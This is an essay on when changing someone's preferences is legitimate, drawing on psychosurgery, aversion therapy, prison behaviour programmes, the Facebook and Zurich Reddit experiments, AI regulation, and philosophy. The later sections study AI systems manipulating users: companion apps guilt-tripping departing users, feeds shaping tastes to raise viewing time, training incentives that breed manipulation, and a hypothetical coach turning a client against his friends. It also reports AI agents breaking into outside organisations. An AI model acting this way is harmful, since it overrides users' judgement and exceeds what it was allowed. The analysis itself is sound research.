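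The first known use of the Commission's new powers concerned hacking. Its AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies' AI agents had broken into outside organisations, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

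The AI Accountability Lab's *Policy Brief on AI Companions* (2026) counted 276 "dark patterns", or designs that mislead or pressure users, in five popular companion apps. Many of these may be lawful under Article 5, which bans a dark pattern only if it also meets other conditions, including harm.

### Two experiments on people who did not know

In January 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of about 689,000 people for a week. Its software showed one group fewer of their friends' positive posts and another group fewer of the negative ones. The first group wrote slightly fewer positive words. Adam Kramer, the Facebook researcher who ran the experiment, estimated the effect at about one emotional word in a thousand.

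Kramer designed the study with two researchers from Cornell University, and they published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2014. They counted users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell's review board decided it did not need to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had seen only the results. Facebook, as a private company using its own money, had no legal duty to consult a review board. After a public outcry, the journal published a statement of concern about consent and users' lack of a chance to opt out, but it did not retract the paper. Facebook later set up an internal panel to review sensitive research.

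In the second case, a committee did look at the plan. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, another AI model first guessed the age, sex and politics of the person being replied to from their earlier posts, so that the argument could be tailored to them. The forum's members had asked for their views to be challenged, but its rules forbade undisclosed AI.

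A university ethics committee had warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. The moderators told users about the experiment in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

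Both experiments caused trouble largely because academics were involved and planned to publish. An American company could run something like the Zurich experiment on its own customers, usually without any committee's approval, and never publish the results.

### Chatbot law and lawsuits in the United States

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An earlier draft also targeted the use of rewards at unpredictable intervals, the schedule that keeps gamblers at slot machines, but legislators removed that part, leaving mostly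 rules on disclosure and crisis care. Disclosure may not protect people very well, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that a warning label did not reliably stop flattery from working.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and sometimes assisted suicide. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users. To win on the first allegation, the states would have to show that OpenAI misled its customers, which is easier than proving that ChatGPT changed what anyone wanted.

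The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Hidden changes to people's preferences fit the part about avoidance well, because people can hardly avoid an influence they do not notice. Substantial injury would be harder to show, much as significant harm is in Europe.

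In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from users' engagement. A year later it was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy, and Axios adds that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

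### What the companies promise

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model needs extra precautions. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm would be likely to result. Five months earlier, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the dangers tracked in its own framework and left the subject to its rules on use and model behaviour.

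OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, forbids them to steer users towards an agenda of their own, including by psychological manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts. It also tells them not to flatter users. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution requires Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It accepts users' reliance on Claude only if they would endorse it on reflection. This gives weight to users' higher-order preferences, which neither Article 5 nor SB 243 mentions.

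These documents state what a company wants its models to do, and each company largely judges for itself whether its models comply. Outside evaluators see what the company agrees to show them, much as the review committees at the Lafayette Clinic depended on Ernst Rodin for information about his own project.

Regulators have some power to hold companies to these promises. The FTC can treat a false public promise as deception. The EU's rules for the most capable models list harmful manipulation among the "systemic risks" (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*), so the AI Office can ask what a company has done about it. In August 2026, ChatGPT became the first chatbot on the EU's list of digital services under stricter scrutiny (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*). Services on that list must assess the risks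 of their design every year and pay for an independent audit.

### Comparison with the safeguards of the 1970s

| Safeguard | 1970s example | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Review beforehand | Oregon's state board had to approve each psychosurgery operation | Companies assess their own systems; EU regulators can inspect the assessments |
| Individual consent | Iowa inmates had to agree in writing to the particular drug | Users accept general terms of service |
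| Right to withdraw | Iowa inmates could stop the injections at any time | Users can leave; the largest platforms in the EU must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling |
| Register of outcomes | Oregon's surgeons had to report results to the board | From July 2027, California will collect yearly counts of the times companion chatbots referred users to crisis services |

Users have a stronger formal right to withdraw than the inmates did, since nobody confines them. But someone who has come to crave a chatbot's company may not want to leave, whereas an inmate who hated the injections had every reason to withdraw. The lack of a register is a more serious problem. When the European Commission looked for evidence of harm, it had to rely heavily on a database compiled mostly from news stories, and these would rarely report a gradual change in what people want.

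Bringing back prior review would have drawbacks. Companies constantly test small changes, such as a friendlier greeting or a new order of search results, and few could wait for a committee each time. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer, who defended Facebook's right to experiment, has pointed out that people often object when a company tests two versions of a product, but not when it imposes either one on everyone without testing. Strict review of experiments could therefore leave companies knowing less about how their products affect people. *Belmont*'s line between research and practice had the same problem in medicine.

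Review could also restrict speech. Charities, churches and political campaigns can use chatbots to make their case, and a board that approved persuasive messages in advance would be deciding which arguments the public may hear. After *Chiles v. Salazar*, American courts would probably be suspicious of such a board. It is less clear how far the Constitution protects a chatbot's own words. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a mother's suit over her son's suicide, to treat the output of the companion chatbot Character.AI as protected speech.

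These objections count heavily against reviewing every message or product test, but much less against reviewing what a company trains a model to achieve. A decision to reward a model for changing people's minds, or for keeping lonely users talking, affects millions of conversations, and an outsider could examine it without reading any of them. Oregon similarly required approval for brain surgery but not for ordinary conversations between doctors and patients. Requiring companies to report outcomes would burden them even less, because they already record how long users stay and could ask a sample of them months later whether they are glad they stayed. Those answers would need careful interpretation, because the chatbot may have influenced them too.

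## Tests for a legitimate change of preference

One can judge an influence on a person's preferences by whether they say months later that they are glad they changed, whether they agreed to the influence beforehand, whether it fitted their preferences about themselves, whether it worked through their judgement, and whether they controlled it. Philosophers have defended versions of all five tests. Each helps to explain what went wrong in some hospital or prison of the last century, but each also gives the wrong answer in at least one case.

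### Consent beforehand

A person's mind and body are her own, so others need her permission to alter them. The Wayne County Circuit Court started from this principle in *Kaimowitz*. It also quoted the psychiatrist Jay Katz, who thought consent was useful for another reason, that a researcher who has to explain an experiment to its subject is more likely to question whether it is worth doing. The Seattle doctors who injected drinkers without naming the drug fail the test of consent. So does Walter Freeman, who advised Howard Dully's parents to tell the boy nothing.

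*Kaimowitz* also showed why a signed consent form may prove little. John Doe's confinement gave him a reason to please his doctors, and nobody knew what the operation would do to him. The judges compared his position with others in which courts already check whether apparent consent was freely given. Courts examine contracts between very unequal parties and wills that may have been made under pressure, and they exclude confessions that are not clearly voluntary. The judges thought a detained patient deserved at least as much protection.

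In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) describes a difficulty that affects free people as well. Paul imagines that Dracula offers to make a woman a vampire. All the vampires the woman consults are enthusiastic, and a friend who has converted tells her that she would have to become one to understand why. Paul calls an experience like this transformative because it both teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned in any other way, and changes what she cares about most.

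Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. A woman deciding whether to become a mother cannot know what it will be like for her or what she will value afterwards. If informed consent requires her to understand what she is agreeing to, she apparently cannot give it.

Some philosophers think Paul exaggerates this ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Elizabeth Harman's argument that people can learn something about parenthood by looking after a much younger sibling or watching a friend become a parent. Paul replies that anyone who has learned enough in this way has already had the transformative experience.

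Doctors face this problem when they seek informed consent. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon (2023), in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*, describe a 55-year-old with cancer of the tongue and the floor of the mouth. Surgeons explained in depth how the operation would affect eating, drinking and speaking, then removed the cancer and rebuilt the mouth with tissue from the forearm. Six months later the patient was resentful and very low, and agreed that the surgeons had explained what to expect, but struggled to say what was wrong. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon argue that informed consent gives doctors too little help with such decisions. Doctors can keep supplying facts that the patient may be unable to use, or they can accept that facts are not enough, but then they cannot tell whether they are helping the patient to choose well.

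However, a patient who is unhappy with the outcome has not necessarily been wronged, because consent settles who makes the decision even if it turns out badly. A commentary on a BMJ blog argues that informed consent never required people "to know exactly who they will become". They have to receive the relevant clinical information, understand it and weigh it voluntarily. This is probably the best reply to Paul, but it works only if somebody has the information and passes it on honestly. Millions of mothers can describe motherhood, however imperfectly, whereas nobody could tell Doe whether the surgery would make him calmer or angrier. Paul also suggests that Dracula's bite may have twisted the vampires' desires, which would make their enthusiasm poor evidence.

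If people cannot know in advance what a change will be like, it helps to let them try it in stages. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested approaching big decisions this way, as couples do when they live together before marrying. The Iowa inmates' right to refuse the next injection had a similar effect.

Consent cannot be necessary for every kind of influence, though. The woman who came to love opera never agreed to acquire the taste, and friends could hardly hold a conversation if they had to ask permission before praising music they like.

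### Approval afterwards

If a person cannot judge a change until she has lived through it, asking her afterwards seems natural. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein give later judgement an important role in their defence of "nudges", which steer people towards a choice but leave the alternatives open. They say nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Patients can also report things that no observer would know. The National Commission was right to take notice when psychosurgery patients said they would choose the operation again, and the British researchers were right to listen to men who still felt damaged by aversion therapy decades later.

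A person may approve of a change in their preferences only because the change itself led them to approve. In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain what he called adaptive preferences, which shift to fit what is available without the person realising it. The fox's contentment does not justify keeping the grapes from him. A patient who has spent 17 years on a locked ward and no longer wants to leave may be in the same position.

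Elster distinguished unconsciously adapting one's preferences to what is available from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's related argument that unconscious changes interfere with people's autonomy because people cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. This suggests checking someone's approval of a change by telling her how it came about and seeing whether she still approves.

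A person may object in advance to a change that he expects to approve of afterwards. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will make him lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if this happens, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. If he later becomes a contented landowner, his contentment is part of the change he warned her about.

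Even a sensible patient's satisfaction can be hard to interpret. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon describe a 50-year-old who had cut off a middle finger with a circular saw. Surgeons could try to reattach it, which would mean months of physiotherapy, or close the stump, which might leave the patient unable to grip small objects securely. The patient wanted to get back to work and chose the simpler operation, and three months later still thought the decision was good. It may well have been, but the patient had experienced only one of the two outcomes and might have been just as satisfied with the other.

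Parents of deaf children face a more serious version of this problem. A cochlear implant, a surgically implanted hearing device, usually has to be fitted before the child is three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who grew up in a deaf community may be unable to judge the value of the hearing life she might have had, and that someone who grew up hearing may be unable to judge the value of life in a deaf community. The child could later be glad of either choice, and if she would have approved either way, her approval is no evidence that her parents chose correctly.

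Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* raises the underlying question of whether a person making such a choice should rely on the values she has now or those she will have later. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves, much as one might combine the preferences of a group. Paul objects that this treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. Pettigrew's method is also a risky way to judge someone else's influence, because an influencer who makes a person easy to please adds many satisfied future selves to the count. This is how the recommender system in the earlier example came to favor video clips.

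Later approval still counts as evidence, especially if the person knows what was done to her, no longer depends on whoever did it and can still object. Disapproval is often better evidence, because people who set out to change someone usually hope that she will be pleased with the result. But regret does not prove that she was wronged, either. Another of Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon's patients, aged 22, heard that correcting a misshapen nose disappoints people more often than many other cosmetic procedures, insisted on the operation anyway, and regretted it six months later.

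### Fit with higher-order preferences

In a 1971 essay, Harry Frankfurt compared an unwilling addict, who has a craving and wishes he didn't, with a willing addict, who has the same craving and is happy to have it. Frankfurt thought that the ability to take sides among one's own desires was essential to being a person. On his view, a doctor who cures the unwilling addict helps him become what he wants to be, but would be imposing a change on the willing one.

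This fits many of the historical cases. The drinkers who volunteered for treatment in Seattle wanted to lose their craving, and many of the patients who now earn vouchers for staying off drugs want the same. The men in START may have wanted to get out of segregation, but the Bureau of Prisons never found out whether they wanted different characters.

Franklin, Ashton and others have applied the idea to AI. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* gives the example of one of its own authors, who dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them because he feels he is missing out. A system that got him to like mushrooms would be helping him, at least if he did not mind its methods. The paper argues that studying what causes a change of taste cannot show whether the change was welcome, so a system has to learn what preferences its users want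 to have. It could ask permission before recommending something likely to change a user's tastes, which the paper compares to film content ratings. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak higher-order preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. For example, a vague wish to enjoy running does not give an app permission to nag someone about it every morning.

But higher-order preferences can also be changed. The same paper on recommender systems concedes that a system might first change what a user wants to want, and then give her the tastes she now wishes for. Similarly, many of the homosexual men who sought aversion therapy in the 1960s wanted to change because the people around them had taught them to, so a doctor who relied on Frankfurt's test alone would have treated them.

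The philosopher Gary Watson asked in 1975 why higher-order desires should have any special authority, since they are only more desires. He thought that what a person considers valuable matters more. That standard would not have helped these men much, because they had also learned to regard their desires as worthless or worse.

Walking past a burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but it will not change her higher-order preference to be healthy. Even if higher-order preferences are generally more stable in this way, stability is a poor safeguard, because a preference rooted in shame can also last for decades. It is more useful to ask where the higher-order preference came from and whether it would survive without the pressure that produced it, as a drinker's wish to be sober often would. Answering these questions requires looking beyond the preference itself to its history.

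A change can be legitimate even if it goes against the person's higher-order preferences. Suppose a man is proud of despising foreigners and hopes he always will. A foreign family moves in next door, and after two years of their company he is ashamed of his old opinions. The family has changed him into someone he did not want to be, but they have not wronged him.

### Engaging a person's judgement

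The neighbours did not wrong the man, because he could judge for himself what they were like. Many philosophers think that influence becomes manipulation when it bypasses this kind of judgement, but they disagree about whether the influence must also be hidden.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Online Manipulation* (2018) that a manipulator covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. Secrecy matters because a person who notices an influence can take it into account. For example, a shopper who knows that a store's slow music is meant to keep her browsing can look at her watch and leave.

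Claire Benn and Seth Lazar say manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, and the paper on recommender systems agrees. Ibrahim and colleagues' study of flattery supports this view, since a warning label did not reliably protect people from a flattering chatbot.

The succinylcholine sessions at Vacaville were not secret either. The therapist still wronged the prisoner, who could not weigh advice while he was unable to breathe. Susser and his co-authors could call this coercion rather than manipulation, but the choice of word makes little difference to whether the prisoner was wronged. Secrecy adds a further wrong by taking away a person's chance to refuse or resist. Companies should therefore have to disclose how they influence people, but disclosure does not make every influence acceptable.

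Some conditioning seems legitimate, even if influence has to engage a person's judgement. The Seattle hospital, for example, does not seem to wrong a well-informed man who asks for emetic treatment and can leave at any time.

The best answer is that he used his judgement when he decided to be treated. A woman who puts her alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom does something similar, because she knows she will not want to get up. In both cases the person uses the method to carry out their own decision. The Iowa inmates vomited too, but the staff had decided which of their habits to eliminate. Conditioning therefore passes the test when it serves a person's decision about whether to change instead of replacing it.

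Mild conditioning that nobody asked for is harder to classify. Examples may include the opera-goer's pleasant evenings with her friend and a car advertisement that shows an empty mountain road. Most such influences are weak, and people can correct them. The opera-goer, for example, will notice if she is bored whenever she goes alone. It seems reasonable to worry more as an influence becomes stronger and harder to correct, but nobody has found a sharp line between legitimate and illegitimate influence, and there may not be one.

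### Self-determination

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that people's values can change legitimately or illegitimately, and that AI systems increasingly affect these changes. She takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns how a government gains and exercises power, and applies it similarly to how values change.

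Three of Ammann's imaginary characters come to love jazz. One man falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for several weeks until he appreciates the music. A woman joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. A third person has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about it, and a few weeks later they are obsessed. All three end up with the same taste, so the taste itself cannot explain why the cult seems so much worse.

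Ammann explains this by the degree to which people determine such a change for themselves, which depends on how far they drive the process and whether they can slow it down, stop it or redirect it. The first man could have given up at any time. The cult deliberately undermined the woman's ability to stop, even if she had joined freely. The recommender's user falls somewhere between them, because nobody forced him to watch the videos but the system may have been designed to be hard to stop using.

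LM, the depressed patient in Nevada, wanted to lose weight and worked out a token economy with her therapist to do it. The prisoners in START's token economy, by contrast, had no say in the goal or the method.

People may not be able to determine their own values. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard 2018) adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. Suppose a woman acquires a new value. If it follows from values she already had, she has only worked out their consequences and has not really changed. If it doesn't, it seems to have come from chance or other people, so she did not change herself. Approving of the new value doesn't solve the problem, because she can only approve of it on the basis of what she already values.

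Callard's solution is that people can work towards a value they do not yet fully grasp, which she calls aspiration. A student in a wine-tasting class may have only a vague idea of what there is to appreciate. She keeps tasting, gets things wrong and sometimes pretends to enjoy it more than she does. She will fully understand her reasons for continuing only if she succeeds. Until then, she is guided by the person she is trying to become, whose values she understands a little better each week. The new value does not follow from her old ones, but she still acquires it through her own work.

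This account allows other people a lot of influence. Callard contrasts aspiration with the case of an investment banker who left Wall Street for clown school. He had wanted to be a clown since his teens, so he mainly needed the courage to ignore his parents. A person learning to value something new depends much more on teachers and friends who already value it, although they cannot do the work for her.

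Suppose a woman goes to the opera because her friend asks her to, without aiming to develop a taste for it, and becomes interested later. If a change of preference were legitimate only when the person had set out to make it, many of the best changes in people's lives would be suspect. For her change to be legitimate, it seems enough that she could have stopped going whenever she liked.

### Childhood and culture

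Children do not choose their first language, their parents' religion or the food they grow up with, and they cannot easily give them up. *Constructive Alignment* cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that people's core values reflect the conditions of their early lives, so a society's values change as younger generations replace older ones. If people's values were legitimate only when they had determined all of them for themselves, no adult would have legitimate values. Nor could anyone start choosing values, because a person needs some values before she can decide which others to acquire.

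Ammann regards the account as provisional and considers parenting and education good test cases. One could extend it by judging an upbringing by what it later enables the child to do. Some parents take their daughter to church every Sunday and answer her questions honestly, so that at 20 she can stay or leave. Others teach their daughter that anyone who doubts will lose their family. Both couples have given their daughter values she did not choose, but the second have also made it very hard for her to reconsider them.

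This allowance for parents does not extend to everyone who wants to improve an adult. Parents have it because somebody has to bring up a child, and she will acquire values from whoever does, whereas nobody had to change what John Doe wanted.

Culture is a different case because it usually has no single author who could wrong anyone. But *Constructive Alignment* points to feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power shapes what people want from work and family life, and how willing they are to obey. A woman who grew up where no woman had a career may not want one because she thought she couldn't have one. It would be condescending to ignore her preference and wrong to condition her out of it. The respectful course is to make careers available to women and let her decide again.

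### When preventing a change is the wrong

Ammann argues that AI systems should avoid both causing illegitimate changes of value and preventing legitimate ones. Similarly, the philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi thinks that people have a duty not to interfere when someone chooses a transformative experience in order to discover who she will become. One argument for this, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, is that people have often been mistaken about what matters, are probably still mistaken about some things, and need the freedom to find out.

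The staff of START tried to cause some changes of mind and may have prevented others by keeping out Ebony magazine and Marxist books. *Kaimowitz* is a harder example, because a rule that protected detained patients from experimental surgery would also have stopped a man who truly wanted it. The danger and uncertainty of the operation justified the rule at the time, despite this drawback. Declining to help someone change is less serious than preventing the change. A free patient whose surgeon refuses to operate can ask another surgeon, but a detained man cannot.

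People can also lose the chance to change even when nobody forbids it. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that exact measures can crowd out the values they are supposed to represent. Students whose schools judge them by their grades will concentrate on what earns grades, and some may never discover that a subject could interest them for its own sake. For all these reasons, keeping everyone's preferences as they are would not be a safe policy.

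### Which tests are necessary

None of these philosophers or courts ranks the five tests. The ranking here is an interpretation of the cases, and others could reasonably weigh them differently.

For adults, two requirements look necessary. The first is that a person must either be able to assess an influence while it is working on her or have freely agreed to it beforehand with the available information. The opera-goer could assess what her friend told her, and the informed patient in Seattle had agreed to the vomiting. The Iowa inmates who never gave valid consent had neither protection.

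The other requirement is control, which is part of self-determination. A person should be able to stop a change while it is happening. If that is impossible, as with surgery, she should at least remain able to think about the change afterwards and act on her conclusion. Lobotomy often destroyed this ability, but the later operations the National Commission studied generally did not. There may be rare exceptions to this requirement, since someone as desperate as Ellen Ionesco might reasonably accept even that loss.

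Later approval and fit with higher-order preferences are only evidence of whether a change was legitimate. The man who stopped despising foreigners had not wanted to change, and people can come to regret choices they made freely and with good information. But if someone is horrified to learn how she acquired a preference, or had clearly hoped never to have it, that is a good reason to look more closely at what happened.

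No single test is sufficient. John Doe signed a consent form, Howard Dully took the news of his lobotomy calmly, and many of the men who received electric shocks had wanted to lose their desires. A defendant who has to choose between prison and aversion therapy may use his judgement well, but the threat still wrongs him. Someone free to stop at every step can still be misled throughout, like the people who heard an AI argue for a conspiracy theory and came away trusting the AI more.

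## Applying the tests to AI systems

No single test is enough, so it helps to check a practice against several conditions at once. The table below breaks consent, judgement and control into seven conditions that an outsider could look for in a hospital, a prison or a piece of software. The entries are rough because most of these practices varied from place to place.

| Condition | Lobotomy | Later psychosurgery | Aversion therapy | Token economies | START |
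|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real consent | Often missing or uninformed | Usual for free patients; doubtful for John Doe | Yes in Seattle today; often not in Iowa | Yes for LM; doubtful at Patton | No |
| Freedom to leave | None after the cut | None after the cut; Doe was also detained | Yes in Seattle; in Iowa only after *Knecht* | Little on closed wards | Refusing meant about a year in worse conditions |
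| Engagement of judgement | No, and it often damaged judgement | Only in the decision to operate | Only in the decision to have treatment | Partly: patients weighed the rewards | Partly, but staff withheld reading matter |
| Whose purpose | Patient's, family's and hospital's | Mostly the patient's; at Lafayette, largely the researchers' | The drinker's in Seattle; the staff's in Iowa | LM's own; often the hospital's | The prison's |
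| No use of basic needs as leverage | Usually met | Usually met, but Doe hoped for release | Met in Seattle; doubtful in Iowa | Not met where patients paid for beds and meals | Not met: showers, exercise and books |
| Reversibility | No | No | Mostly, though some patients report lasting harm | Largely | Probably; some men soon reverted |
| Independent checking | Almost none | Rodin's own committees, then a court | None in Iowa before the lawsuit | Careful records, few outsiders | None before the lawsuit |

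The conditions tended to fail together. Where staff pursued a purpose of their own, they usually also neglected consent, made refusal hard and judged the results themselves, because one institution held the person, set the goal and kept the records. START is the clearest example. Oliver noted that its goal was to prepare men for ordinary prisons, not for society at large. When the goal belonged to the person, as it did for LM and for the drinkers who now volunteer in Seattle, the person had usually consented and had a way out. Reversibility did not follow this pattern. Brain surgery was irreversible even for patients who chose it and were glad of it, while charging patients for meals was wrong even though a hospital could have stopped overnight.

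Well-meaning staff did not make up for the lack of outside review. In *Nurses and subordination*, Dickinson, Cook and colleagues (2013) interviewed 15 nurses who had given British patients treatments for "sexual deviation". Some believed their role was to follow any order they received. According to *An Inclusive History of LGBTQ+ Aversion Therapy*, some of the nurses who gave these treatments were themselves queer and thought they were helping people who were unhappy with their sexuality. *Lesbian and bisexual women's experiences of aversion therapy in England*, which traced about ten women who had the treatment, found that the doctor who endorsed it was usually the hospital's own medical director. An article from the Alicia Patterson Foundation quotes a critic named Opton, who warned that professionalism would not restrain behaviour therapists in institutions, because administrators would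 have to replace any who failed to use their full power. An engineer who makes a feed less absorbing may face similar pressure.

### Where AI differs

Most people can close a feed or a chatbot, so they don't face the pressure that made consent so doubtful in hospitals and prisons. But they may also never be asked for their consent, as John Doe was when he was given a form to sign. If a feed changes someone, it does so through thousands of recommendations, none of which seems important enough to need permission or to make her think of leaving.

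The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that hundreds of millions of people see AI-generated content every day, and that much of this content's influence is harmless or even beneficial. At this scale, even a rare harm can affect thousands of people, but a review of one design covers everyone who uses it.

Some users can't stop using an AI system. A pupil has to use the AI tutor her school has chosen, and an employee may have to use the company's assistant. The older cases apply almost directly in those settings.

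### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Some definitions of manipulation require intent, which an AI system may not have. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the competing definitions by four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to whatever they affect, and from there to the reward. In a recommendation feed, for example, one path may run from the recommendations to a user's tastes to her viewing time. A system with this incentive may not act on it, for instance because it has too little data to discover how. A chatbot can also acquire manipulative habits without the incentive, by imitating novels and web pages that contain them.

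Carroll and colleagues define intent without assuming that the system has a mind. Under their definition, a system intends to do something if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. This is hard to establish for a language model, because it is hard to tell what the model predicts about the world. They discuss testing whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. An engineer could test a companion app that pleads with departing users by retraining it on simulated users who leave faster when it pleads. If the pleading stops, that is good evidence that the app had been pleading because doing so kept users from leaving.

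In discussing covertness, Carroll and colleagues argue that an influence is persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully accepts it, and coercion if they know about it but do not accept it. Neither category fits guilt trips, which *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats as a classic problem for definitions based on secrecy. Like nagging, guilt trips are obvious to the person subjected to them but need not involve a threat. Harm is also an uncertain guide, because measuring it again raises the problem of choosing a baseline.

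Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a definition of manipulation, but they say that nobody can rule out AI systems learning to manipulate people without their designers intending it. For example, an app may plead with users more often because pleading keeps them talking. Its training then explains the influence in much the way that an intention would explain a person's. This weakens the objection that a system without intentions can no more manipulate people than a landslide can coerce the drivers it stops, since stopping drivers does not make landslides more frequent.

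The responsibility still lies with people. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that to be manipulative, a person need only have an aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. That fits a company that trains a feed to increase viewing time and never checks how the feed increases it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests a related test of whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence law.

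### Four designs

Suppose a man who loses money at online casinos signs up for an AI coach because he wants to get rid of his urge to gamble. The coach explains how casinos make their profit and asks him what he was feeling before each bet. It also shows him casino graphics while reading out his losses, until the graphics put him off. He knows about all these methods and can cancel.

This coach is legitimate, even though the last exercise is a mild form of aversion therapy, because the user agreed to the methods as well as the aim. It is harder to judge what the coach should do if he tells it at midnight to unblock a casino, since he hired it to resist that request. He could settle this beforehand by agreeing to a one-day delay before the coach unblocks anything. That is short enough to leave him in control, which a year-long delay would not be.

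The verdict would change if the coach used a method the client had not agreed to. Suppose its training rewards days without a bet, and it has learned that clients bet less after quarrelling with the friends they bet with. It starts disparaging those friends to him. He still wants to stop gambling, but he never agreed to have anyone turn him against his friends.

A school uses an AI tutor to cultivate a nine-year-old's taste for mathematics. Her parents approve, but she cannot give the kind of consent the gambler gave. The tutor sets her problems slightly harder than those she can already solve and lets her find the patterns herself. It is meant to influence her. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that orders mathematics exercises to improve learning would be useless if it did not try to affect what pupils believe.

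The tutor is legitimate because it engages the child's judgement. She comes to like mathematics by doing it, and she can still find it dull. The tutor would become manipulative if it told all children they had a rare gift to get them to do more exercises. The praise would work equally well on a child without a gift, and a nine-year-old can't easily check it. The seven conditions don't cover the effects of scale, which matter even when the tutor is honest. An enthusiastic teacher reaches a few dozen pupils, but one AI tutor could draw a whole generation towards the same subject. A country might then have too few musicians, even if no individual child had been wronged.

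A video feed trained to maximise viewing time is harder to judge, because people welcome much of what it shows them. It might introduce a woman to a cellist she loves for the rest of her life. It might also draw her into a 40-part series that she keeps watching only because she has already sat through 25 parts. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a feed could learn to exploit this effect. The feed receives the same reward for the cellist as for the series if she spends the same number of hours watching each.

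The feed fails because of its purpose. It is trained to favour any change in her that increases her viewing, whether or not she has reason to welcome the change. This judgment concerns the feed's design, so it holds even if the feed has not transformed anyone. Field experiments have mostly found small effects. *Manipulation and the AI Act* observes that someone who stays on a platform unwillingly may miss only the chance to do the laundry, but that the lost time can add up to years.

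Training the feed on a different reward could reverse the verdict. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would want to spend on a platform next month, and later whether they approve of how they have changed. A feed trained to follow a user's answers could still introduce her to cellists. But the company would have to let her watch less if she asked to, which conflicts with its interest in keeping her watching.

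Some companion apps already discourage users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps, using a language model to play the user. The model said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers recorded the app's reply. They repeated this 200 times for each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies tried to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. Some replies implied that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer. Others hinted that the companion had something more to tell the user, or described it grabbing the user by the arm.

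De Freitas and colleagues then tried such replies on 1,161 American adults who had just talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds when the chatbot said an ordinary goodbye, and 98 seconds when it replied that it wanted to say one more thing. Curiosity explained this increase, but enjoyment did not. About three-quarters of the people who answered any of the manipulative replies repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite.

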